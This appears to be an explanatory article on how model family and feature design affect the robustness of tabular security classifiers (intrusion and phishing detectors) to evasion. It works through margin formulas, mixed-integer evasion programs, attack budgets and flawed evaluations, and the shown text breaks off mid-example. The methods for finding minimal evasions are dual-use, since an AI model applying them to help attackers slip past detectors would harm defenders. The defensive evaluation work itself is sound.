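# Model choice or feature design: what determines the adversarial robustness of tabular classifiers

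## Tabular classifiers, features and evasion attacks

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each row of a table to a class. In computer security, a row describes a network connection, a website, a file or a payment, and the classes are usually malicious and benign. Each column holds a feature, which is a measured property such as the duration of a connection or the age of a website's domain. Logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting are common models for this task.

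Attackers have a reason to change what the columns measure. An intruder who suspects that a detector measures traffic rate can slow down, and a phisher can shorten a web address. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct under such deliberate changes. It could plausibly depend on the model family, the features, or both. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* that the features determine it. Testing this claim takes care because "model" and "features" each cover several things, and changing one can change the other without anyone noticing.

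### From packets to a verdict

Suppose an attacker guessing passwords on a remote server opens a connection and tries a few logins, which the server rejects. This exchange travels over the network as a stream of packets. A flow extractor groups packets with the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol into one flow, as *NetSentry* (2022) describes.

CICFlowMeter extracted the features in CIC-IDS2017, a benchmark dataset of staged attacks and ordinary traffic that many intrusion studies use. As *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) explains, the direction of a flow's first packet counts as forward. The tool then computes more than 80 statistics, many of them separately for each direction, and writes them to a row of a CSV file. The arithmetic is simple. LycoSTand, for example, a rival extractor that *A Novel Approach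 to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) describes, sets every feature to zero when a flow begins and updates it with each new packet. Suppose the password-guessing flow has 12 packets forward and 10 back, 3,000 bytes in all, over 2 seconds. Its row will contain those four numbers, a rate of 1,500 bytes per second, the smallest, mean and largest packet sizes, and many other statistics.

The extractor has to decide when a flow ends, and that decision affects the feature values. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), CICFlowMeter lacks the active timeout that is standard in NetFlow and IPFIX, the usual formats for flow records, so the same traffic can yield different rows in a laboratory and in a company network. *NetSentry* also traces an error to CICFlowMeter's rule for closing a TCP connection. The rule split connections into fragments,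 some only two packets long, and one malicious fragment got the wrong direction and, as a result, a benign label.

The next step is choosing the columns. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) drops flow identifiers, addresses, ports, timestamps and columns that never vary, leaving 82 numeric features. *ConCap* (2025) keeps the ports but groups them into three categories: well-known (coded 0), registered (1) and dynamic (2). Under that coding, moving from port 80 to port 443 leaves the row unchanged, but moving to port 8080 changes it. Zaro's features don't record port changes at all.

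Many pipelines then rescale the columns so that a byte count in the millions is comparable to a ratio below one. The model gives the finished row a score, and the decision depends on whether that score exceeds a threshold. Zaro sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for benign flows held back for this purpose, so about one benign flow in a hundred raises a false alarm. If the password-guessing flow scores 0.93 and the threshold is 0.40, the detector raises an alert.

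### The three model families

Write the row as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and the score as $f(x)$, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

One more unit of a feature moves the sum by the same amount whatever the other features are.

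The other two families build on decision trees. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing a single feature with a threshold (is the duration below 1.5 seconds?), and the answers lead to a leaf that holds a number. A random forest averages $K$ such trees:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k(x),$$

where $T_k(x)$ is typically the share of malicious training examples in the leaf that $x$ reaches. The training algorithm grows each tree independently, on a random resample of the rows, and lets each split choose from a random subset of the features.

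Gradient boosting adds trees up:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\Big).$$

Here the trees depend on one another. Chen and Guestrin (2016) describe the procedure in *XGBoost*, the paper behind a widely used implementation. At each step, the algorithm adds the tree $g_k$ that most reduces the error left by the previous trees, and shrinks its contribution by a factor $\eta$ so that later trees can correct the remaining error. A penalty on the number of leaves and the size of their values keeps the trees simple.

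*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) treats random forests and boosted trees as the same kind of model, a sum of trees with a cut-off. They differ mainly in how the trees are built. Both produce a score that changes in steps, whereas the score of logistic regression changes smoothly, so attacking tree ensembles requires different methods from attacking logistic regression.

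### What the attacker knows and controls

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that a deployed model classifies it as benign. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) defines the attack formally. The attacker starts from an example $x$ and looks for an $x'$ that gets the other label, within a feasible set defined by the attacker's capabilities.

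The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker knows about the model. With full knowledge, the attacker has the model's weights or trees and can compute the best change directly. With query access, the attacker submits inputs, reads the scores and keeps the changes that lower them. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the real model, so they train a substitute and attack that, hoping the same inputs will also fool the real model. Zaro uses all three types of attack.

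*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang et al., 2025) tests only attackers with full knowledge of the model, because this gives an upper bound on vulnerability. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024) considers such an attacker implausible for phishing. Most phishing attempts fail anyway, so a phisher has little reason to put much effort into any one of them, and earlier researchers needed more than 24 hours of queries to reverse-engineer one client-side detector. The phisher in *Multi-SpacePhish* therefore knows only some of the features and never sees the model's decisions. Full knowledge is better for comparing models, since a model cannot then look robust merely because the attack was clumsy. A test with limited knowledge is more informative about the damage a defender should expect.

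An attacker's knowledge is of little use unless they can also control some of the features. A feature is controllable if the attacker can change its value without defeating the purpose of the attack. Under Zaro's rule for network flows, attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. This makes 42 of the 82 features controllable, including forward packet sizes, timing and duration. Attackers cannot change server responses, TCP flags or initial window sizes. Some features are harder to classify. Zaro counts bytes per second for the whole flow as controllable, although it depends partly on the victim's replies.

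Some controllable features also take little time or effort to change. A phisher can get a free certificate for a website within a day, but making a new domain look old and well visited takes weeks or months, longer than most phishing campaigns last.

### Changing the row and changing the real object

Most experiments simulate an attack by changing a row of numbers directly, which is easy to do. A real attacker sends packets, and the feature extractor computes the row from them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the space of rows the feature space and the space of real objects, such as packets, the problem space. The mapping from problem space to feature space usually cannot be inverted exactly, because many different flows share a row and some rows correspond to no flow.

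Suppose an attack algorithm finds that the password-guessing flow would pass as benign if its duration were 4 seconds. With 3,000 bytes, the rate must then fall to 750 bytes per second. A row with a duration of 4 seconds and a rate of 1,500 describes traffic that cannot exist. Padding the packets to raise their mean size also changes the byte total and the rate, whether or not that helps the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features. They also list four conditions for a real change: the attacker can make it, the malicious function survives, the object looks plausible to a human inspector, and ordinary filtering does not undo the change. Studies of network attacks often do not check these conditions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that even studies that alter actual packets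 fail to test whether the attack still works afterwards.

A realizable change is one that some actual flow, file or website could produce. Zaro approximates this by recomputing eight identities, such as rate equals bytes divided by duration, after every step of the attack, but acknowledges that some rows that pass may still not match any possible packet sequence. Yuan and colleagues point out that an attacker who has broken into the detector can write into the row directly, and could record a 40-character web address as having 20 characters, or even 0. Impossible rows are then a real threat, but this attack is much harder to carry out, and most attackers don't break into the detector.

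### Budgets and measures

Without a limit, an attacker can always evade the classifier, even if only by sending a benign flow instead of a malicious one. Researchers therefore set a budget for the attacker in their experiments, using three main methods.

A limit on the largest change allows every controllable feature to move, but none by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

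This $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its practical meaning depends on how the features are scaled before it is applied. Zaro takes a signed logarithm of each feature and divides by its standard deviation. On that scale, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ lets a typical controllable feature grow by a factor of about 1.9, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ by a factor of about 5.

A limit on the number of features changed lets an attacker alter a few features by any amount. Kantchelian and colleagues note that it favours sparse, localized changes, while the limit on the largest change favours small changes spread across the row. The count of changed features can also be weighted so that some features count for more than others.

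The remaining option is a limit on total cost:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i) \le B.$$

Kireev and colleagues argue for measuring changes by cost, using the example of a fraudulent payment with two features, an amount and a device. There is no sensible distance between an Android phone and an iPhone, but a fraudster knows what the switch costs. Costs can also differ by direction, since raising a value may be harder than lowering it. He and colleagues instead measure how noticeable a change is, by how far the row has moved and how unusual the move is. That suits a loan application that an officer will read, but cost seems the better guide for flow records, which few people look at one by one. However, somebody has to set the costs. Allagan and colleagues assign one unit to a change that takes up to a day and four to one that takes several weeks, and their argument depends more on the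 order of the costs than on the exact figures.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked malicious inputs that the model classifies as benign, and it depends on which inputs are included. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious flows, and an attack gets 45 of those 90 past it. Kireev and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives a success rate of 50%. The formula in *TabAttackBench* averages over all inputs, which gives 55% if the 10 flows already missed stay missed. Robust accuracy on these malicious flows is 45% either way.

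Minimal evasion cost (MEC) drops the fixed budget and asks for the cheapest way through:

$$\text{MEC}(x) = \min \{\, c(x, x') : \text{the model calls } x' \text{ benign} \,\}.$$

Allagan and colleagues compute the MEC exactly for each phishing site that the model detects. They try combinations of changes in order of increasing total cost until one evades detection. The share of these sites with MEC above $B$ is the share that the model still detects when the attacker has budget $B$. An inexact search can miss evasions, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

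### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The question is how much robustness changes when the defender replaces only the model family, and how much it changes when they replace only the features, for a given population of malicious objects, attacker and false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate must be fixed because a classifier that calls everything malicious is impossible to evade.

"Architecture" may mean the model family, its settings (such as the number and depth of trees), or the training procedure, which can include attacked examples or constraints on the model. If a boosted model trained on attacked examples beats an ordinary random forest, the training may explain the entire difference. "Feature design" may mean which features the defender selects, how the defender encodes or scales them, or whether the attacker controls their values.

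A tree only compares each value with a threshold, so a rescaling that preserves the order of the values barely changes its predictions. But the same $\varepsilon$ now represents a different change in packets or seconds, so the measured robustness can rise or fall even though the tree is unchanged. Encoding has a similar effect. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, so switching from one device to another alters two columns, and a limit on the number of columns changed would count the switch twice. When the features vary, it is safer to define the budget by what the attacker does to the real object.

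Allagan and colleagues hold the features fixed and vary the model. They compare logistic regression, a random forest and two implementations of gradient boosting, using the same 30 website features and the same prices, on 300 phishing sites that all four models detect. The models' false-alarm rates may still differ, because each model uses a cut-off of 0.5 on its own score.

Comparisons between datasets are much harder to interpret. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) uses two popular ones, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017, which differ in their features, extraction software, attacks and simulated networks. If a random forest resists evasion better on one of them, any of these differences could be the reason. CIC-IDS2017 itself exists in several versions. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists two later ones that researchers made by running repaired or rewritten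 extractors over the original packets. A cleaner test of features would extract two feature sets from the same packet capture and train the same model family on each.

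## How linear models and tree ensembles are evaded

For logistic regression, an attacker who knows the weights can calculate the smallest successful change with one division. For a tree ensemble, the same task can take a solver minutes or days. This difference complicates any comparison of model families, since a model may look robust only because the attack was unsuited to it.

### The margin of a linear model

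The function $\sigma$ in logistic regression always increases, so comparing the score with a threshold $\tau$ amounts to comparing the weighted sum with $\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$. Call the difference the margin:

$$m(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b - \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The model classifies a flow as malicious when its margin is above zero. The password-guessing flow, with a score of 0.93 and a threshold of 0.40, has a margin of about 3.0.

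Let $C$ be the set of controllable features, and let the attacker change each of them by at most $\varepsilon$. Shifting feature $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $w_i\delta_i$. The attacker therefore lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one, and each contributes a reduction of $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The margin reaches zero at

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m(x)}{\sum_{i \in C} |w_i|}.$$

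If the absolute values of the detector's weights on the features the attacker controls add up to 6, the password-guessing flow evades detection once each of those features can move by 0.5. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) notes that closed-form answers of this kind exist only for the simplest models, such as linear classifiers.

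Only controllable features appear in the denominator, so if the attacker can no longer control a feature, its weight drops out of the sum and $\varepsilon^*$ rises. The formula also assumes that every feature can move the full distance in the direction that helps the attacker. When a limit prevents this, as when a packet count cannot fall below zero, the attacker needs a larger budget.

For example, suppose a model has three features $a$, $b$ and $c$, each scaled from 0 to 1, and its margin is $2a + b + 3c - 3$. A malicious row at (0.9, 0.6, 0.8) has a margin of 1.8. If the attacker controls all three features, the weights sum to 6 and the margin reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where the row is (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). If the attacker cannot change $c$, the remaining weights sum to 3 and the required budget doubles to 0.6. The row is then (0.3, 0, 0.8), with $b$ at its minimum.

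### Sparse weights and even weights

If the budget limits the total change rather than the change per feature, the attacker does best by changing only the feature in $C$ with the largest $|w_i|$. The smallest total change that succeeds is $m(x)$ divided by that $|w_i|$. In the example, lowering $c$ alone by 0.6 is enough, whereas moving all three features by 0.3 each takes a total of 0.9.

Whether a linear model should concentrate its weight on a few features depends on how the attacker can change the input. Suppose two models give the same flow a margin of 0.5. One puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, and the other puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features, all scaled from 0 to 1. If the attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, evading the concentrated model takes $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but evading the even model takes only 0.05, because the effects of 100 small changes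 add up. If the attacker prefers to change a few features by a lot, changing one feature by 0.5 is enough to evade the concentrated model, but evading the even model requires moving at least five features across their whole range.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) connects this trade-off to training. Most linear models are trained with a penalty on the size of the weights. Under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to training against worst-case shifts of the data, and the kind of penalty determines the kind of shift. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) drives many weights to zero and protects against small changes to every feature. Penalizing the largest absolute weight keeps the weights even and protects against large changes to a few features. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*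 (2018) also finds that sparse weights are optimal for a linear classifier when an attacker can make small changes to every feature, but that dense weights can be nearly optimal when the attacker is limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs.

Demontis and colleagues tested the few-features case on spam and on malware in PDF files. They used linear support vector machines, which differ from logistic regression in their training loss. The spam filter had 200 features, each recording whether a word was present, and the PDF detector had 114 keyword counts. In both tests, the model with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

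The PDF test also showed that the evenness of a model's weights is a poor guide to its security when the attacker can change features in only one direction. Removing keywords may break a malicious PDF, so the attacker could only add them. Adding a keyword helps the attacker only if its weight is negative, and a model's weights can be very uneven without including any large negative ones. One of the models was more secure than the standard support vector machine although its weights were less even.

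Kantchelian and colleagues compared two logistic regressions that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, both with a test error of 1.5%. The one with an L1 penalty was considerably easier to evade. They attribute this to its large weights on a few pixels. The calculation above predicts this weakness against attackers who concentrate their changes on a few features.

### Why gradients fail on trees

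Many standard attacks follow the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction the gradient indicates. On logistic regression, this single step is exactly the best change derived above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and, after each one, brings any feature that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.

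The gradient of a tree ensemble's score is zero almost everywhere. If a tree's only threshold for duration is 1.5 seconds, 0.2 seconds and 1.4 seconds lead to the same leaf. The score jumps at the threshold and is flat on both sides, so an attacker can't tell from the slope at 1.4 seconds that there is a jump at 1.5.

Each leaf corresponds to a box, which is an interval of permitted values for each feature. A row falls into one leaf per tree, and the score is constant where those leaves' boxes overlap, so each flat region is also a box. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses this to turn evasion into a search over combinations of leaves. Once the attacker has picked a combination, the nearest row in its box is easy to find. Features already inside their interval stay unchanged, and the others move to the nearest edge. Picking the combination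 is the hard part. An ensemble of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has $16^{100}$, or about $10^{120}$, ways to choose one leaf per tree, although many are impossible because they require, say, a duration both below 1 second and above 2.

### Exact evasion as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues published the first exact method for this search in 2016. They proved that even deciding whether any row gets the opposite label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every ensemble. But the proof uses trees built to encode a logic puzzle, and trained ensembles are often easier to search. For those, they wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

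The program has a variable for each question in the trees, equal to 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and a variable for each leaf. Four kinds of constraint tie them together:

- Answers about the same feature must agree. If the duration is below 1 second, it is also below 2.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf.
- The active leaf must match the answers on the path to it.
- The values of the active leaves must add up to the opposite label.

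The solver then minimizes the distance from the original row. This distance is easy to write down because the answers to the trees' split tests determine which interval each feature lies in, and the best value in an interval is the one closest to the original.

A small ensemble shows how this works. Take the same row, (0.9, 0.6, 0.8), and three trees with one split each. One tree classifies the row as malicious if $a$ is at least 0.5, and the other two do the same for $b$ and $c$. The majority decides. Let $p_a = 1$ mean that the attacker pushes $a$ below 0.5, which takes a change of 0.4. The changes for $b$ and $c$ are 0.1 and 0.3. The program is

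$$\min t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \ge 0.4\,p_a,\; t \ge 0.1\,p_b,\; t \ge 0.3\,p_c,\; p_a + p_b + p_c \ge 2.$$

The solution with the smallest budget flips $b$ and $c$, at 0.3 (strictly, slightly more, to get below the threshold). If the attacker cannot change $c$, then $p_c = 0$, and the attacker must flip $a$ and $b$, at a budget of 0.4. Fixing $c$ doubled the budget for the linear model but raises it by only a third here.

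Now suppose that two of the three trees split on $c$ and the other on $b$. The last constraint becomes $p_b + 2p_c \ge 2$. If the attacker cannot change $c$, no choice of $p_b$ satisfies this constraint, so no budget is enough. If the attacker can change $c$, a budget of 0.3 is enough to evade the ensemble by changing $c$ alone. Heavy reliance on one feature is therefore the best design when the attacker cannot control that feature, and a very poor one when they can.

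*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver reports that a program has no solution, this proves that no evasion exists within the stated limits. A failed attack does not prove this. The program can also minimize any linear objective, so the evaluator can weight changes to some features more heavily than others. Extra constraints can rule out some impossible rows. For example, Kantchelian and colleagues show how to require that exactly one column of a one-hot group equals 1.

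Finding an exact solution can take a long time. Zhang and colleagues measured 375 seconds per example on an ensemble for handwritten digits with 200 trees for each of ten classes. Kantchelian and colleagues gave up on one ensemble they had trained on attacked examples because the solver was still searching after a day.

Andriushchenko and Hein show a shortcut for ensembles in which every tree has a single split. If the change to each feature is limited separately, an evaluator can treat the features one at a time, finding the lowest total score for each among the few intervals within reach and then adding these minimums. This works with any number of trees and takes little more time than sorting the thresholds.

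For deeper trees, the same paper instead gives a conservative bound. The method takes the most benign leaf the attacker could reach in each tree and adds up the scores of those leaves. If the total is still malicious, the row is provably safe. Otherwise, the row may or may not be safe, because reaching those leaves may require contradictory changes. For example, one tree may be most benign for short flows and another for long ones.

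### Averaging in forests and adding in boosting

Random forests and gradient boosting both sum the outputs of their trees and apply a cut-off, so the exact program is the same for both. They differ in how much each tree can contribute to the sum.

In a forest of $K$ trees, each tree's output lies between 0 and 1, so no tree can move the average by more than $1/K$. An attacker who wants to lower a score from 0.93 to a threshold of 0.40 in a forest of 100 trees must change the leaf reached in at least 53 of them. Boosting has no such cap, and its early trees usually make the largest corrections. A few of them may account for much of the score, although the shrinkage factor and the penalty on leaf values limit this.

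The ensemble with one split on each feature is evaded differently if its trees add numbers instead of voting, even with the same splits. In this example, the tree for $c$ contributes $+2$ or $-2$, the other two each contribute $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and a total above zero counts as malicious. The row starts at 3. Lowering $c$ by 0.3 brings the total to $-1$, so changing one feature is now enough, where the majority vote required changing two. With $c$ fixed, the total cannot fall below 1 and evasion is impossible, whereas the majority vote could be evaded at 0.4.

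Averaging does not always protect a forest, because changing one feature can switch the predictions of many trees at once if they all split on it. Letting each split choose from a random subset of features makes this less likely, but an informative feature will still appear in many trees.

In the digit experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues, the random forest and the boosted trees were the two easiest models to evade under all four distances tested, even though they made far fewer errors than logistic regression on unaltered digits. The attacks on all three models were exact, so a weak search can't explain the ranking. But the attacker could change all 784 pixels independently, which has no counterpart in network traffic.

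### How a weak attack makes trees look robust

ZOO is a query attack that estimates the gradient without access to the model's internals. It nudges one feature, queries the score again, and divides the change in score by the size of the nudge. On a tree ensemble, the nudge usually stays inside a region where the score is constant, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack moves in an effectively random direction.

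Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how misleading this can be. They trained a random forest and XGBoost on one dataset of phishing web addresses and three of network flows, then attacked them with ZOO and two other query attacks, Square Attack and HopSkipJump. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that push the score towards an error. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels. It finds the boundary between the classes and moves along it. The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The robustness index in the table is the average accuracy as this maximum change rises from 0 to 0.3.

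| Data (number of features) | Model | Accuracy without attack | Index, ZOO | Index, HopSkipJump | Index, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
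| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely affected XGBoost, whose index was 0.980, while Square Attack brought the index down to 0.362. ZOO's weaker result was not due to a lack of queries, since it used 980 per example at each budget on these data and Square Attack used 150. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not lower XGBoost's index. Across five random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks on XGBoost was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset.

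XGBoost appears more robust than the random forest on all four datasets when tested only with ZOO. Under Square Attack, the forest is much more robust on the phishing data and less robust on UNSW-NB15, and the gaps on the other two datasets are small. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute ZOO's greater success against forests to the smoothing effect of averaging. That is plausible, but their forests also had deeper trees than their XGBoost models (up to 12 levels against 6 on two datasets), and deeper trees have more thresholds that a small perturbation can cross. The artefact also affects forests. On UNSW-NB15, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack was 0.622 for the forest, slightly more than XGBoost's 0.587.

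The Square Attack figures may overstate or understate robustness. A random search with 150 queries can miss evasions, which makes the models look too robust. The attacker could also change every feature independently, including ones that no real attacker controls, which makes the models look too fragile. The experiment cannot show which error is larger.

Even attacks that do not estimate slopes can make much larger changes than necessary. On the 200-tree digit ensemble, Zhang and colleagues compared the average change that each attack needed with the exact minimum. Their own search starts from a successful evasion and switches one tree's leaf at a time to bring the row closer to the original. It needed 2.07 times the minimum and took 0.237 seconds. A random search designed for trees needed 4 times the minimum, and HopSkipJump needed 8.36 times. Another label-only attack needed 13.93 times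 the minimum, so an evaluator who relied on it would overstate the model's robustness by a factor of almost 14.

Voting makes label-only attacks harder. In the three-tree example, pushing $b$ below its threshold changes the vote from 3–0 to 2–1, but the label stays the same, so the attacker can't tell that the move helped. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by widening the search until some row receives another label, then moving that row's features back towards their original values. The paper reports success rates above 90% across many tabular models. But a search that keeps widening will nearly always succeed eventually, so the success rate is a poor measure of robustness without the size of the changes.

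Transfer attacks can mislead in the same way. A change that barely crosses the substitute model's boundary may stop short of a threshold in the real model. In one of Zaro's tests, a neural network still detected 75.8% of malicious flows under a transferred PGD attack, but only 22.0% when PGD used the network's own gradients.

Poor settings can weaken even a suitable attack. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) found that PGD did less damage to neural networks than single-step FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack. PGD was run with ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.1, while the budget went up to 0.3. Later increasing the step size to 0.1 on UNSW-NB15 lowered the index under PGD from 0.761 to 0.674, below FGSM's 0.713.

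### What a sound test requires

For logistic regression, the evaluator should calculate whether evasion is possible instead of searching for an evading input. If the limit is on the change per feature, the evaluator applies the margin formula to only the controllable features, respecting the range and direction in which each can move. If the limit is on the number of features changed, the evaluator multiplies each weight by the distance its feature can usefully move, then adds up the largest products until their sum exceeds the margin. Both calculations are exact as long as the features move independently. When identities such as rate equals bytes divided by duration link the features, the calculations include changes the attacker cannot make, and a search that enforces the identities is more accurate. PGD works for that search if its steps are large enough to use the whole budget.

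For tree ensembles, the exact program is the best test when it finishes. For each malicious input, the solver either finds an evasion, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Counting the undecided inputs as robust would inflate the score, so the evaluator should report a range. The evaluator should also check each evasion on the real model, because the solver's rounding can put an input that lies on a threshold on the wrong side of it.

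If the ensemble is too large for the solver, an attack and a bound can still give a range for the smallest change that evades it. The leaf-by-leaf search of Zhang and colleagues finds a change that evades the ensemble, which gives the upper limit, and the bound of Andriushchenko and Hein gives a lower limit, below which no change can evade it.

An attacker with only query access who tries each feature at the two ends of its allowed range can miss a narrow benign interval in the middle. Zaro therefore adds a search that reads the thresholds from the trees and tries values just below and just above them. This requires access to the model, which a defender testing their own detector has. A random search such as Square Attack is a useful complement because it changes several features together.

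An attack is suspect if PGD does worse than FGSM, if a transfer attack beats a direct one, or if the planned attack achieves no more than random noise of the same size. Accuracy that hardly falls as the budget grows is another warning sign, but it can be genuine, as an exact search confirmed for Zaro's tree ensembles. Testing more than one kind of budget also helps. When Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees to resist changes to a few features, the trees became easier to evade with small changes spread over many.

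## Limits that the features place on every classifier

An attack, however thorough, tests one trained model at a time. To show that the features determine how robust a classifier can be, researchers need an argument that covers every model that could use those features, including models nobody has trained. They have made several such arguments, but one of the most quotable proves much less than it seems to.

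### Features that no attack can change

If a detector uses only columns that the attacker cannot change, each row is identical before and after the attack, so any classifier gives it the same score both times. This holds whether the model is a logistic regression or a random forest, and whether or not the attacker has a copy of it.

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, makes this precise. The attack orbit $O(x)$ is the set of rows that the attacker can reach from $x$, including $x$ itself. A representation $\phi$ is any function that turns the raw row into a model's inputs, and it is orbit-invariant if

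$$\phi(x') = \phi(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in O(x).$$

A classifier $g$ that receives only $\phi(x)$ then gives $g(\phi(x')) = g(\phi(x))$, which completes the proof.

Li applies this to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. It uses held-out examples to set a threshold so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, 95% in Li's tests. This guarantee normally fails once an attacker alters the traffic. With an orbit-invariant representation, the attacked flow gets the same set as the original, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label.

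Deleting columns is one way to get invariance, and combining them is another. If an attacker can delay a whole connection but cannot stretch it, the start and end times change but the duration does not. Coarse coding, such as grouping ports into categories, is a third way.

Finding out which columns stay the same is harder, because derived columns such as rates change with the columns used to compute them. Li therefore changes the controllable fields at random, recomputes everything that depends on them, and drops every column that changes. Li tested this on RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, using three language models that Li had fine-tuned to classify flows from a text description of their features. For each flow, the attacker tried 20 random changes and kept the one that most lowered the model's score for the true label.

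| Fields the model uses | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | All three | 99.4–99.6% | 5–12% |
| Controllable fields blanked, derived fields kept | LLaMA3-8B only | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| The 5 fields that never moved | All three | 85.7–92.2% | Unchanged |

The guarantee came with a loss of 7 to 14 points of accuracy on unaltered traffic. It may also have made LLaMA3-8B less accurate under attack. That model classified 93.2% of attacked flows correctly when it kept the derived fields, but only 85.7% with the five safe fields. A stronger attack search than 20 random tries might reverse this result.

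Li cautions that random probing can miss a dependency that appears only under larger changes, so the experiment confirms invariance only for the tested attack on one dataset. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a system that scores the full row and falls back on the safe fields for some inputs.

A more serious limit is that the proof takes the list of controllable features as given. The five fields Li treats as safe include the flow's duration, which a password guesser can lengthen by waiting between attempts, and the number of packets the server sends back, which depends partly on how many requests it receives. The theorem is exact, but in this experiment its guarantee covers only an attacker who can't change either field.

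### The cost-floor proposition

Few defenders will give up every feature that an attacker can change, so it matters what happens when some cheap ones remain. Allagan and colleagues offer a proposition about this. Let $c_{\min}$ be the price of the cheapest single feature change, and let $\alpha$ be the share of detected phishing sites that can get past the classifier $f$ with one change at that price. Then

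$$\Pr(\text{MEC} \le c_{\min}) \ge \alpha.$$

If $\alpha$ is at least one half, the median MEC is therefore at most $c_{\min}$.

The proposition holds because the sites counted in $\alpha$ are a share $\alpha$ of all detected sites, and each has an evasion that costs $c_{\min}$. At least that share therefore has a minimal evasion cost (MEC) of $c_{\min}$ or less. When all prices are positive, the share is exactly $\alpha$, because a budget of $c_{\min}$ covers exactly one change at the lowest price, and the proposition only restates the definition of $\alpha$.

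In their abstract, Allagan and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that no classifier can raise the corresponding quantile of the MEC above $c_{\min}$ unless the features or the prices change. This doesn't follow, because $\alpha$ depends on the classifier. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that the size of $\alpha$ depends on the decision boundary, and their corollary about several classifiers assumes that each has a share of at least $\alpha$.

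A small example shows the gap. Suppose a detector has two features, a certificate that costs one unit to fix and a domain age that costs four. Every phishing site in the sample has a suspicious certificate and a new domain. Three models use the same table:

- One flags a site if its certificate is suspicious. Every site can evade it for one unit, so $\alpha = 1$ and the median MEC is 1.
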